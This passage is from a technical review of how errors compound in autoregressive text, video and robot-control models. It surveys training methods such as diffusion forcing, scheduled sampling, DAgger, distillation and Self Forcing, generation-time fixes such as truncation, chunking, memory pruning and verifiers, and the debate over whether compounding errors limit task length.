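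A frame of pure noise carries no information, so the model also trains on histories with missing parts. Because it receives the noise levels as input, it can make full use of clean frames and rely less on noisy ones. Chen and colleagues prove that under certain conditions this training maximises a lower bound on the likelihood of the sequences, so the corrupted histories don't bias the model towards a wrong distribution.

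The researchers trained a recurrent network this way on videos of *Minecraft* and of walks through mazes. Its rollouts remained stable for 1,000 frames, far longer than the training clips, while rollouts from the same network trained with teacher forcing soon broke down. The researchers show this with sample videos and report no measure of drift. They also marked the network's own frames as slightly noisy during generation, so the stability may not be due to the change in training alone.

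In a robotics test, an arm had to swap an apple and an orange using a spare slot. The model succeeded in 80% of attempts, and in 76% when the researchers added visual distractions or covered the camera, marking the affected observations as noisy. A next-frame diffusion model, which had to treat the disturbed images as accurate, succeeded in 48%. The improvement came partly from marking the bad observations, but during generation nothing marks which of a model's own samples are wrong.

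Hu, Volhejn and colleagues (2026), in *MIRA*, provide a direct comparison. They trained two models with a billion parameters each to simulate the car-football game *Rocket League*, one with teacher forcing and one with diffusion forcing, using the same compressed frames, batch size and schedule. Lower scores mean that the generated videos are statistically closer to real ones:

| Training method | Distance for single frames after 4 seconds | Distance for short clips after 4 seconds |
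|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 32.5 | 944 |
| Diffusion forcing | 10.7 | 163 |

Over five minutes, the frame distance stayed low with diffusion forcing and was about ten times higher with teacher forcing.

The histories probably explain only part of the gap. The teacher-forced model learned from one target frame per clip, while diffusion forcing gave a target for every frame. The difference was already threefold at four seconds, the length of the training clips. The paper's default is also to add slight noise to past frames during generation, and it mentions no exception for this test. If the teacher-forced model was given these noisy frames, they were a kind of input absent from its training.

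Diffusion forcing doesn't always prevent drift. Wang and colleagues scored the picture quality of 50-second videos automatically and measured how much lower the score was for the whole video than for its first fifth. The drop was 11.3 points for a generator lightly adapted with diffusion forcing and 12.0 for one trained with teacher forcing. It was only 1.0 for SkyReels-V2, which was also trained with diffusion forcing but on a much larger scale. The generators differ in too many ways to identify what caused the contrast, but the results show that the training objective alone doesn't determine how stable a model will be.

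The representation of the frames also affects stability. Hu and colleagues compressed frames either with a pretrained image network or with one they trained from scratch for the task. The network trained from scratch reproduced real frames more exactly, but the world model built on it had a frame distance of 22.5 after four seconds, compared with 10.7 for the model built on the pretrained network, and drifted 1.7 times as much over five minutes. Hu and colleagues suggest that the pretrained network places similar scenes close together, so a slightly wrong prediction still corresponds to a valid scene. If so, more errors would point along the data manifold instead of away from it.

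### Scheduled sampling

Scheduled sampling, which Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2015, randomly chooses at each position whether the model's next input is the word from the training sequence or a word sampled from the model. Early in training, the input is nearly always the word from the training sequence, and sampled words become more frequent over time. Whichever is used, the target is still the next word in the training sequence.

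On image captions, this raised the BLEU score from 28.8 to 30.6. Using the model's own words from the start of training lowered it to 11.2. Using random words from the vocabulary as the replacements gave a score of 29.2, so most of the gain depended on using the model's own words.

Later that year, Huszár's *How (not) to Train your Generative Model* showed that scheduled sampling can favour a wrong distribution even with unlimited data. Suppose half of all sequences are "New York" and half are "Hong Kong". If the training sequence is "New York" but the model samples "Hong" as the first word, scheduled sampling puts "Hong" into the history and trains the model to predict "York" next.

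Let s be the probability of using a sampled first word, and assume the model already samples both first words equally often. A sampled word matches the recording half the time by luck. After "Hong", the target is therefore "Kong" with probability

(1 − s) + s/2 = 1 − s/2

and "York" with probability s/2. Log loss rewards the model for reproducing these frequencies:

| Share of sampled first words (s) | "New York" or "Hong Kong" | "New Kong" or "Hong York" |
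|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |

When all the inputs are sampled from the model, the best strategy is to ignore the first word. Huszár shows this more generally for two-step sequences. As sampled inputs replace real ones, the optimum approaches a model that gets the frequency of words at each position right but chooses each word independently of the other. Training on more data brings the model closer to this wrong optimum.

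The problem is smaller when something outside the history determines what comes next. A photo of a dog on a beach restricts the caption whatever the previous word was, which may be why scheduled sampling did well on captions. In a system with a single correct trajectory, such as the slot car, the recorded next position is still the right target after a slightly wrong prediction, because it leads back to the true path. A story has no single correct continuation, so after a few sampled words the recorded text no longer fits what came before.

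Training on histories that include sampled words also takes more computing time, because the model has to generate those words first. With teacher forcing, a transformer can process all the positions in a recorded sequence at once.

### Asking the expert

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, gets the missing target from an expert. Ross and colleagues introduced it for imitation learning:

1. Train a controller on recordings of the expert.
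2. Let the controller act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of them.
4. Add these answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and repeat from step 2.

The expert doesn't have to be in control during step 2. If the controller steers a car to the edge of the track, the new example pairs the view from the edge with the expert's correction. Keeping the old data prevents the controller from forgetting how to drive in the middle while it learns about the edge.

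In the kart-racing game, more recordings of the expert did not reduce how often the kart fell off the track. DAgger produced a controller that never fell off after 15 rounds of training. This is direct evidence that the controller learned to recover, because the additional data came from situations that plain imitation rarely includes. The earlier guarantee of at most uTε extra bad steps applies to this kind of training if the expert can recover and the controller can learn the corrections.

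The main drawback is the time required of the expert, who has to judge thousands of situations that someone else created, often without feeling how the car responds. For text, the expert would have the even stranger task of giving the probability of every possible word after "I took a long of".

### A larger model as the expert

Another language model can supply those probabilities. In on-policy distillation, a small "student" model writes a response, and a stronger "teacher" model reads it and gives its own probability for every word the student wrote. Training then reduces the average of

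log(student's probability) − log(teacher's probability)

over the student's words. If the student gave "of" a probability of 0.01 and the teacher gave it 0.0001, this choice incurs a penalty of 4.6 nats. If both gave it the same probability, there is no penalty. The average over many responses is a KL divergence, but with the student's distribution in the place that the true distribution has in ordinary log loss. It heavily penalises words the teacher considers very unlikely, which are the kind that can derail a rollout. It penalises missing alternatives less, so the student's output can become less varied.

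The teacher only has to process the response, which is faster than generating one. But it has to run during training, and the method is simplest if both models use the same tokenizer.

*MiniLLM* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether training a student model on its own text reduces compounding, using the excess-error measure of Arora and colleagues. With ordinary distillation, the excess error kept growing with the length of the text. With training on the student's own text, it was lower and stopped growing after about 150 tokens. The teacher also served as the reference for measuring errors, so the result shows that the student stayed closer to the teacher, not necessarily that it wrote better text.

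Later papers mostly report overall ability. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) compares two ways of further training an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned from responses written by stronger models. Before this training, the model solved 55.0% of problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised this to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. These results are strong evidence that on-policy distillation is efficient, but they don't show whether the student made fewer mistakes or recovered from more of them.

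A teacher may not always show the student how to recover from errors. The expert in DAgger tries to drive well, but a language model is trained to predict how text continues. If a ledger has two errors in ten lines, a model that predicts real ledgers well will assign a higher probability to further errors. Likewise, a teacher given the student's bad text may predict a bad continuation, which the student then learns to match.

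A teacher with additional information can avoid this. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) uses one model as both student and teacher. The student is given only a mathematics problem, while the teacher is also given a correct solution when judging the student's words. The method matched or exceeded reinforcement learning while generating several times fewer tokens. It needs reference solutions, and the evaluation again measured correct answers, not recovery from particular errors.

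### Rewards for whole outputs

In reinforcement learning, the model writes a complete output and a program scores it, so individual steps need no targets. Training makes every choice in the output more likely if the score was better than expected and less likely if it was worse. The model generates the earlier steps it continues from, and a response that goes wrong and then recovers still earns a reward.

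Ranzato and colleagues applied this to text in 2015. Random exploration would almost never produce a good sentence from a vocabulary of thousands of words, so they began with teacher forcing. They then used the reward for only the last few words of each output and gradually extended it towards the beginning. The table compares their method with teacher forcing and with a form of scheduled sampling. Higher is better:

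| Task | Teacher forcing | Mixed histories | Reward for whole outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (ROUGE-2) | 13.0 | 12.2 | 16.2 |
| Translation (BLEU) | 17.7 | 20.1 | 20.7 |
| Image captions (BLEU) | 27.8 | 28.2 | 29.2 |

Mixing the histories brought most of the gain for translation, but only the reward helped for summaries. The researchers used the same score for the reward and the test, so part of the improvement came from optimising that score directly.

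An overall score doesn't show whether a model improved by making fewer mistakes or by recovering from them more often. In the two-state chain with an error rate ε = 0.001 and a recovery rate r = 0.01, 9.1% of steps are bad in the long run. Either halving ε or doubling r lowers this share to 4.8%. Results from current reinforcement learning are ambiguous in the same way, because it usually rewards correct final answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that such training raised one model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 15.6% to 71.0%. The model also began to re-examine its earlier steps more often, but the increase in accuracy doesn't show how much this contributed.

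Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) did separate the two, in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash answer mathematics problems, then asked it to look for errors and answer again. Training rewarded a correct second answer and gave a bonus for improving on the first. The last two rows follow from the paper's figures:

| | Before training | After training |
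|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 52.6% | 60.0% |
| Second answers that were correct | 41.4% | 64.4% |
| Wrong first answers that the model fixed | 10% | 15% |
| Correct first answers that the model spoiled | 30% | 2% |

Before training, asking the model to check its work made it less accurate. After training, checking helped, mainly because the model had almost stopped changing correct answers to wrong ones. It improved less at fixing wrong answers, although the problems it still got wrong on the first try may have been harder on average. This is evidence that the model can recover when a user asks for a second look. The best evidence for recovery within an uninterrupted rollout is still the finding that thinking models could ignore a history of wrong sums.

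Reinforcement learning gets little information from each output. A solution with thousands of tokens may receive a single score that doesn't show which step went wrong, so training needs many complete rollouts. It also needs a reliable way to score them, which is easier for arithmetic than for a story.

### Self Forcing for video

*Self Forcing* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to train video generators on their own complete rollouts without a reward or a recording to match. During training, the model generates a video of about five seconds in chunks, each conditioned on the chunks it has already generated, as it would in use. Two other networks then evaluate the whole video with noise added. One has learned the distribution of videos from a stronger teacher, and the other continually learns the distribution of the model's current videos. The difference between their estimates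 shows how to change the video to fit the teacher's distribution better.

This avoids the mismatch in scheduled sampling. If the student's video shows a dog turning left, training doesn't compare it with a recording of a dog turning right. Any continuation is acceptable as long as the whole video looks like one the teacher could have produced.

Self Forcing's quality score fell by 1.1 points on the 50-second test by Wang and colleagues, while the other generators' scores fell by 11 to 12 points. The comparison isn't controlled, because Self Forcing also had a teacher with 14 billion parameters, about ten times the size of the student. The method's main drawback is that it needs this teacher, a second evaluating network and several stages of training.

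OneFixer, the system by Jeon and colleagues, takes less compute to train because its task is more constrained. It cleans up rough computer renderings of streets for driving simulators. The model generates a sequence from its own earlier frames, but each frame also starts from a rendering that shows where the road and the cars are, so the matching camera image is still the right target even if the previous frames contain errors. Training on these sequences matched the final quality of a pipeline based on Self Forcing in under half the GPU-hours. The model also ran for 900 frames after training on sequences of 93. Models that generate scenes from scratch have no such rendering, so they may not get the same saving.

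### Longer practice

Training on five-second stretches cannot correct errors that first appear after 20 seconds. *LongForcing* proves that even perfect short stretches don't guarantee a correct long sequence. For example, suppose one process tosses a fair coin 99 times and then sets the hundredth result so that the total number of heads is even, while a second process does the same but makes the total odd. In both processes, any stretch of 99 or fewer results has the same distribution as fair coin tosses, yet they have no complete sequence in common.

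The paper's method keeps the training procedure of Self Forcing but replaces the teacher with one adapted to longer videos, so that it can evaluate rollouts of up to 20 seconds. As described earlier, this more than halved the drift score after 59 seconds. The results for intermediate lengths are less regular:

| Practice rollouts | Following a user's commands for 60 s | Visual drift over 60 s (lower is better) | Overall score, 30 s text-to-video |
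|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 64.4 | 56.6 | 81.9 |
| 10 seconds | 56.2 | 60.2 | 78.0 |
| 15 seconds | 83.4 | 43.3 | 79.2 |
| 20 seconds | 88.3 | 42.4 | 82.8 |

Training on 10-second rollouts gave worse results than training on 5-second rollouts in all three columns. Each length had its own teacher, so a weak teacher may have cancelled out the benefit of longer rollouts. The improvement at 20 seconds likewise comes from both longer rollouts and a different teacher.

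Training the long-video teachers took 256 GPUs for the interactive version and 32 for the text-to-video version. The final stage of the student's training took only eight. Generation takes no more compute than before.

Training on long sequences isn't necessary in every setting. The largest model by Hu and colleagues trained on short clips with diffusion forcing, yet its quality held steady for five minutes, the longest they measured, and they saw rollouts continue for hours. Generation probably drifts less in a game with fixed rules, a few arenas and constant player input than in open-ended video.

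### Correcting a frozen model

Retraining a whole generator takes a lot of compute, but Wang and colleagues show that training a small addition to it is sometimes enough. Their method, Clean Forcing, freezes the original model and trains a corrector with 5.9 million parameters, 0.4% of the model's size. The original model acts as the teacher and predicts from a clean history, while the corrected model predicts from a degraded one. Both receive the same partly finished frames, and the corrector learns to remove the difference between their predictions.

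The clean histories can be real videos or clips that the model generates itself. A five-second clip contains little drift if the model generates it in one piece, without feeding its output back in. As in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, the model with better information provides the training signal for the same model with worse information.

At first, the corrector learns from rollouts that the uncorrected model produced. Once it is active, it changes the rollouts and meets new errors. The researchers therefore generate more rollouts with the corrector switched on, add them to the training data as in DAgger, and also penalise the damage that each corrected chunk does to the next. The table shows the results over 50 seconds:

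| Generator | Drop in quality score |
|---|---|
| Original model | 11.3 |
| With corrector, trained on generated clips only | 1.7 |
| With corrector, 40 real clips added | −0.2 |

The version that used only generated clips had a drop of 4.8 without the second stage of training. In blind comparisons of the last ten seconds, people preferred the best corrected version to the original in 93% of judgments and to Self Forcing in 84%. Training took about one day on a single GPU, and the corrector adds no computation during generation because it can be merged into the model. On a model ten times as large, the drop fell from 15.7 to 1.0.

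One failed variant took the partly finished frames from a real video instead of the rollout. Those frames could show a different scene from the generated history, a mismatch like the one in the "Hong York" example, and drift got worse. Using the rollout's own frames for both predictions removes this conflict.

However, corrected scenes tend to stay close to their opening. Stronger correction usually went with less change, perhaps because the clean examples were short clips in which little happened. The corrector is also specific to one model, and it kept only about a quarter of its effect on drift when applied to a closely related version. A corrector trained for Self Forcing increased the drop in quality from 1.1 to 8.3 points. Self Forcing's remaining errors were about ten times smaller and less consistent, so the corrector's own inaccuracies probably outweighed the errors it removed.

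### Errors outside the model's own rollouts

Training on rollouts covers the mistakes the model tends to make by itself. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this isn't enough when a planner uses the model. A planner tries many sequences of actions in the model and carries out the one with the best predicted result. Some of these sequences lead to situations unlike any in the recordings, where the model may predict success for a plan that would fail.

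Searching over plans makes such errors more likely to matter. Suppose the model wrongly predicts an excellent result for one plan in 1,000. A planner that considers 1,000 random plans has a 63% chance of including at least one such plan, and will then prefer it to sound ones. The model's average error on recorded data would barely reflect this problem.

If D(u) is the true cost of a plan u and D̂(u) the predicted cost, You and colleagues prove that the chosen plan costs at most

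2 × (largest difference between D̂(u) and D(u) over all the plans considered)

more than the best plan. The factor of 2 covers the worst case, in which the model makes the chosen plan look better than it is and the best plan look worse. Because the largest difference can lie outside the recorded data, the researchers conclude that rollout training leaves a planner's success unchanged.

Their own experiment doesn't fully support this. They trained models with either a one-step loss or a loss on multi-step rollouts, three of each, and used them for planning:

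| Task | One-step loss | Rollout loss |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a way between two rooms | 88.0% success | 88.7% success |
| Pushing an object into place | 84.7% success | 91.3% success |

The second row suggests a benefit, although much of the difference comes from one poor run with the one-step loss. The researchers also measured how much the models amplified a small push away from familiar states, a quantity close to the stretching factor L. It rose to about 10 or 11 during training with either loss, so rollout training seems to have helped without making the models much less sensitive in unfamiliar states.

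For ordinary generation the argument is weaker, because no planner searches for the model's errors. A generator trained on its own rollouts learns from the states it visits, including those off the data manifold. Errors can still compound when use differs from training, for example when a rollout runs much longer or a user gives unusual commands. You et al. recommend collecting data from the unfamiliar states or penalizing plans that lead there. Either would address errors that more training on familiar rollouts would miss.

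## What can be changed at generation time?

Users of a trained model can still decide how to choose each word, how often to feed the output back in, what to keep in the context and whether to check the result. Some of these changes prevent initial errors, while others stop errors from spreading or repair them. They usually take much less computation than retraining, although a few need a small extra network or a model trained to produce several steps at once.

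### Cutting off unlikely words

Most words that could derail a text, such as "of" after "I took a long", have a low probability, so a program can prevent many first errors by excluding improbable words. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable words. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to at least p. Lowering the temperature τ shifts probability from unlikely words to likely ones without excluding any. The program raises every probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1.

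Suppose that after "I took a long", a model gives "walk" a probability of 50%, "time" 20%, "bath" 15%, "drive" 8% and "look" 5%. The remaining 2% is spread evenly over 20 words that would all be mistakes. If every step had probabilities like these, a 200-step rollout would have a 1.8% chance (0.98^200) of containing no mistakes. The table compares sampling from these probabilities with other ways of sampling. Its log losses are for text in which people use the five good words in the same proportions as the model does.

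| Sampling method | Chance of a mistake per step | Clean 200-step rollout | Chance of "walk" | Log loss (nats per word) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2% | 1.8% | 50% | 1.33 |
| Temperature 0.8 | 0.5% | 37% | 59% | 1.33 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.006% | 99% | 78% | 1.53 |
| Tail cut off | 0% | 100% | 51% | 1.31 |

Cutting off the tail does no harm here because it contains only mistakes, but real tails also contain rare words that people use. If a writer needs one of those words once in 1,000 words, 18% of real 200-word passages contain at least one. The truncated model can never write those passages, and its log loss on them is infinite. A low temperature doesn't exclude any word, but it also makes good alternatives rarer. At a temperature of 0.5, the chance of "look" falls from 5% to 0.8%.

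Cao and colleagues measured this trade-off in real models at temperatures between 0.8 and 1. Lower temperatures reduced entropy but raised log loss on human text. Entropy and log loss matched at similar temperatures in small and large models, as one would expect if their outputs drift at similar rates.

These methods can also make a repetition loop harder to leave. In the earlier lunar crater example, plain sampling had a 12% chance of leaving the loop during each copy. Top-p sampling at p = 0.98 keeps only the repeated word at each step, because that word alone has a probability of 0.99. The model then cannot leave the loop unless that probability falls below 0.98.

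### Calibration without the trade-off

Truncation treats all improbable words alike. The correction that Cao and colleagues proved could avoid the trade-off also considers what is likely to follow each word. It makes the new probability of a word proportional to

p^(1+α) × e^(−αF)

where p is the word's original probability, F is the total entropy expected in the rest of the text if the model chooses that word, and α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose "siesta" and "of" both have a probability of 0.001, but F is 400 nats after "siesta" and 430 after "of". With α = 0.1, "of" becomes about 20 times less likely than "siesta". A rare but sensible word can therefore keep much more of its probability than one that would derail the text.

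The procedure starts at the last step and works backwards, choosing for each step the α that gives the lowest log loss on real text. Setting α to zero would leave the step unchanged, so the best α cannot make the log loss worse. At the best α, the sum of the next word's log loss and the entropy expected after it has the same average for real words as for sampled ones. Across all the steps, this makes the model's total entropy equal to its total log loss.

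Computing F exactly would take too long, so the proof assumes that an efficient learning algorithm can predict it from the text so far, with a small average error on new examples. Cao and colleagues find this plausible because neural networks can learn many kinds of prediction, but they have not tested it. The procedure also needs a separate predictor for each possible word at each step. With 1,000 steps and a vocabulary of 50,000 words, it needs 50 million predictors, each trained on sampled continuations. Looking only a few steps ahead would take less computation but weaken the guarantee.

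### Feeding output back less often

Action chunking, in which a robot controller carries out several actions before taking a new observation, can stop initial errors from growing, though it does not prevent them. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*.

In a simplified example, a system left alone shrinks any deviation by 20% per step, but the controller's reaction may triple the deviation each time it observes the system. If it observes every step, the deviation can grow by a factor of 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 per step. If it observes only every ten steps, the factor for the whole chunk is at most 3 × 0.8^10, or about 0.32, so the deviation shrinks. Chunks of five steps are already long enough for this. If the controller's reaction multiplied the deviation by 9 instead of 3, chunks of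 ten steps would be enough, because the necessary length grows only with the logarithm of this factor.

The researchers prove that, if the chunks are long enough, the total squared error over a run is at most a constant times the controller's error on the expert's runs, and that this constant does not depend on the length of the run. The theorem requires a system in which disturbances die away without steering. The controller's plans must also be stable in its internal model of the system, which need not be accurate.

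The benefit of chunking comes from carrying out several actions between observations, rather than from predicting several actions at once. In a simulated task of hanging up a tool, Zhang and colleagues trained models to predict different numbers of actions, then varied how many the robot carried out before its next observation. Carrying out slightly more actions raised the success rate sharply, while the number predicted mattered much less. The robot's low-level controller corrected its position throughout, which made the system stable. In a simulated running task without this stability, chunking badly reduced performance.

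Text has no outside system that damps errors, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. Choosing several words independently of one another could also produce combinations like "Hong York". Video generators avoid this problem by producing the frames of a chunk together. Zhang and Agrawala compared versions of FramePack that generated one, four or nine compressed frames at a time. They measured drift by scoring how recognizable people's bodies, hands and faces were and comparing the first and last 15% of each video. Larger chunks reduced the drift, but only from 20.9 percentage points with one frame at a time to 19.1 with four and 18.1 with nine.

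### Generating the end first

Changing the order of generation had a larger effect. In one version of FramePack, the model generates the beginning and end of a video together, then fills in the middle. In another, which suits videos that start from a user's picture, it generates the last section first and works backwards. Each new section then lies between the user's picture and an existing section, and the model moves towards a clean picture that its own errors cannot change. Fixed reference points like these mainly stop errors from spreading.

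The table compares the three orders with the same compression and nine frames per section. The first three result columns show the difference in score between the start and end of a video, in percentage points. The last column shows a rating calculated from people's choices between pairs of videos.

| Order | Clarity | Match with the prompt | Bodies and faces | Amount of motion | Preference rating |
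|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards | 3.2 | 7.5 | 18.1 | 93.0 | 1080 |
| Both ends first | 2.7 | 4.8 | 13.7 | 77.4 | 1144 |
| Backwards | 2.4 | 3.7 | 12.0 | 88.8 | 1225 |

On this rating scale, a 145-point gap means people would choose the backwards version over the forwards one about 70% of the time. Zhang and Agrawala suspect that drift, rather than better movement, explains the forwards version's high motion score.

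The drift measure favours the version that generates both ends first, because it compares the start of a video with its end and this version produces both in the same pass. It could also miss damage in the middle. The preference ratings are better evidence because people watched the videos. In Zhang and Agrawala's own figures, drift fell by only about a quarter to a half on these measures, although they say that access to even one future frame gets rid of it.

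Much of the benefit may come simply from having a fixed reference. In a separate comparison, the difference for bodies and faces was 9.3 points with a fixed anchor image, 8.6 with backwards generation, and 19.9 with repeatedly extending a video from its latest image. But the anchored generator produced less motion than backwards generation, scoring 75.0 against 89.3.

FramePack's unusual generation orders require extra training, about 48 hours on a cluster of GPUs for each version in the first table. They are also unsuitable for live video. Backwards generation produces the opening last, so nobody can start watching until the whole stretch is finished. If a player turns left after five seconds, the new direction may contradict an ending the model has already generated. Shaulov and colleagues also note that generating key frames first rules out real-time streaming.

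### Removing suspect parts of the history

A live generator can instead remove damaged material from its context. The sliding window that helped with running sums dropped the oldest turns whether or not they contained mistakes. TokenTrim, the method by Shaulov and colleagues, acts only when its patch-by-patch comparison flags a chunk of video. It then discards the chunk, removes the stored history at the 10% of positions that changed most, and generates the chunk again. This repairs some errors and keeps the damaged history from affecting later chunks. TokenTrim accepts the second attempt even if it also looks abnormal.

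On 30-second videos, TokenTrim raised an automatic quality score from 75.1 to 79.7 for the generator Rolling Forcing and from 75.9 to 81.8 for Self Forcing. It made generation take 8% longer with Rolling Forcing. In a blind comparison of drift, people preferred the TokenTrim version 42% of the time and the original 15%, and otherwise had no preference.

However, the full method also uses a separate technique to improve the first chunk. Without that technique, Rolling Forcing scored 77.3, so removing suspect history accounts for only about half of the gain. Even that half includes the effect of regeneration itself, because the published ablations don't test regeneration without removal. Removing 20% of the positions instead of 10% lowered the score to 68.3, well below that of the unmodified generator.

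Other methods learn which past frames to keep. *Learning-to-Memorize* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the video generator unchanged and trains a small network to score past frames. Training rewards the network for keeping few frames while preserving the output the generator would produce with its full history. It also penalizes the network for keeping frames to which the researchers added noise. During generation, the context holds 21 compressed frames, including 14 long-term references and the three most recent frames. A newer frame can replace a long-term reference if it scores well over several steps.

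The table compares this method with Self Forcing, the generator it uses, which drops the oldest frames. It also includes LongLive, a separately trained generator that always keeps its opening frames. Higher scores are better.

| Generator | Quality at 30 seconds | Quality at 240 seconds | Motion at 240 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self Forcing | 78.4 | 67.8 | 24.2 |
| LongLive | 80.7 | 79.4 | 40.6 |
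| Learning-to-Memorize | 81.2 | 80.2 | 52.3 |

The learned memory kept quality nearly steady for four minutes and added less than 1% to the generation time. It beat LongLive slightly on quality and by more on motion. This fits the researchers' view that fixed opening frames can keep a scene from changing as much as it should.

Choosing frames at random gave a score of 79.9 at 30 seconds, so over half of the gain over Self Forcing did not depend on how the network scored frames. But the network did learn to detect some damage. In one test, its average score was 0.61 for clean frames and 0.19 for frames damaged during a rollout.

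A frame can be wrong without looking damaged. In one failed video, a zebra had two heads in several early frames. The memory was slow to drop these frames, and the second head remained in later ones. In another video, a new house appeared after waves swept across the scene. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that errors such as a change of identity can still spread. Removing frames works best when the remaining frames show what the scene should look like, and they can't show this if the first frames are already wrong.

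### Checking and trying again

A verifier is a program or model that judges whether an output is correct. If it can also judge unfinished outputs, the generator can go back as soon as something goes wrong. Miranda argues that the generator can then recover from errors that would have ruined the output, so the two-state chain describes the system better than (1 − ε)^T. This is a hypothesis to test, and Miranda gives no measurements.

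Checking for mistakes during generation, rather than only at the end, can save a lot of work. With a 2% chance of a mistake per step, generating complete 200-step outputs until one has no mistakes takes 57 attempts on average, or about 11,400 steps. Checking each step and redrawing the bad ones takes about 204. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a more extreme example. A generator writes zeros and ones at random, and the only acceptable output is a string of D zeros. Generating whole strings takes an average of 2^D × D steps, while checking every symbol takes 2D. For D = 20, that is about 21 million steps compared with 40.

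These figures assume a perfect verifier. If it missed one mistake in ten but never rejected a good step, the chance of a clean 200-step output would be 67%. Redrawing a single step may also fail if the history already makes a mistake likely. The generator then has to erase several steps.

Botta and colleagues report the clearest measured improvement from doing this. They trained a small transformer to complete strings of two kinds of brackets, then tested it on prompts with an unusual mix of the two. They collected strings in which the model had made a mistake and restarted it just before the mistake. Without a verifier, it completed only 33% of these strings correctly.

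The verifier was a single-layer network that read the transformer's internal state. It had learned from 792 examples and was about 93% accurate at telling correct strings from faulty ones. When it detected a mistake, the program erased the last few symbols and filled the gap with the model's most probable choices. The table shows the share of correct completions:

| Symbols erased each time | Up to 1 correction | Up to 2 corrections | Up to 4 corrections |
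|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42% | 46% | 52% |
| 4 | 50% | 63% | 76% |
| 6 | 60% | 76% | 92% |

Erasing more symbols helped because the unusual history contributed to the mistakes. In a separate test that forced the model to go back once without consulting the verifier, erasing one symbol gave 37% correct completions and erasing eight gave 79%. But the prompts made up at least 25 of the 32 symbols, so erasing eight always removed part of the prompt. A user who wants the model to continue a particular text might not accept that.

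The strings in the table were also the ones on which the model had failed before, and the verifier had trained on most of those failures. On 10,000 new prompts with the same unusual mix, the improvement was smaller but still clear:

| Sampling method | Errors without verifier | Errors with verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 462 | 200 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 240 | 179 |

Truncation and checking therefore work well together, since the verifier can catch some of the mistakes that truncation fails to prevent.

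The evidence from a more practical task is weaker. Botta and colleagues had CodeLlama, a language model for programming, write tests for a simple Python function. With a verifier, the share of requested tests that were correct and different from the others rose from 66.0% to 71.4%. But the standard error of the first figure was 4.2 points, so the difference may be due to chance.

Checking each step can also distort the distribution of outputs, even with a perfect verifier. Suppose a generator produces three random bits and must include at least one zero. All seven valid strings should be equally likely. The verifier rejects nothing until the string begins with 11, and then it forces the last bit to be zero. The string 110 therefore appears a quarter of the time, and each of the others an eighth.

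Small verifier errors can compound too. Suppose the verifier's scores favour one style of continuation by 1% at every step. After 200 steps, the odds of that style have grown by a factor of 1.01^200, or about 7. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that apparently harmless verifier errors can cause standard methods to fail badly in this way. The paper's method, VGB, moves through a tree of unfinished texts. At each point it either adds a step or goes back, with probabilities that depend on both the language model and the verifier. The paper proves that this makes generation more robust to the verifier's errors, and VGB did better than standard methods on several measures in both artificial and real language tasks.

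## Do compounding errors limit how long a language model can work?

Yann LeCun is the best-known proponent of the view that compounding errors limit how long a language model can work. His slides for a March 2023 debate at New York University included one titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed", and Miranda traces the argument to his 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. The argument centres on the formula (1 − ε)^T for the chance of generating T tokens without a mistake, where ε is the chance of a mistake at each token. The result falls exponentially towards zero as T grows.

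The argument assumes a constant error rate ε, independent errors and no recovery. Even if all three assumptions hold, the limit depends on ε, so no single limit applies to all language models.

### From step accuracy to task length

Sinha and colleagues turn the formula round. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the number of steps it can complete with an overall success rate of s is

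H = ln(s)/ln(p)

| Accuracy per step (p) | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising a model's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% lets it work ten times as long, even though the gain looks minor on a test of single steps. If the error rate halves at regular intervals, the length of task a model can complete doubles at the same intervals. Task length can therefore grow exponentially across generations of models even while each model's success rate declines exponentially with length.

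LeCun's argument would set a permanent limit only if error rates stopped falling. Some may fall slowly. For example, the entropy measurements by Cao and colleagues on prose improved little with model size.

### Are all tokens equally risky?

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reject the assumption of a constant error rate. They argue that the risk lies mostly in a few key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, while grammar and the surrounding text nearly determine the rest. If k of the n tokens are key tokens, then

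P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

where e_key is the error rate on key tokens and e_non the much lower rate on the others. Research they cite found that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context.

Concentrating the risk makes almost no difference by itself. With an average error rate of 0.1%, a 1,000-token answer has a 37% chance of containing no errors. If 90 key tokens carry all of that risk, at 1.1% each, the chance is still 37%. The model gains only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. The table starts from 90 key tokens in 1,000, with an error rate of 1% on key tokens and none on the others:

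| How the number of key tokens grows | Chance of no errors, 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to length | 40% | 0.01% | about 0 |
| With the square root of length | 40% | 6% | 0.01% |
| With the logarithm of length | 40% | 30% | 22% |
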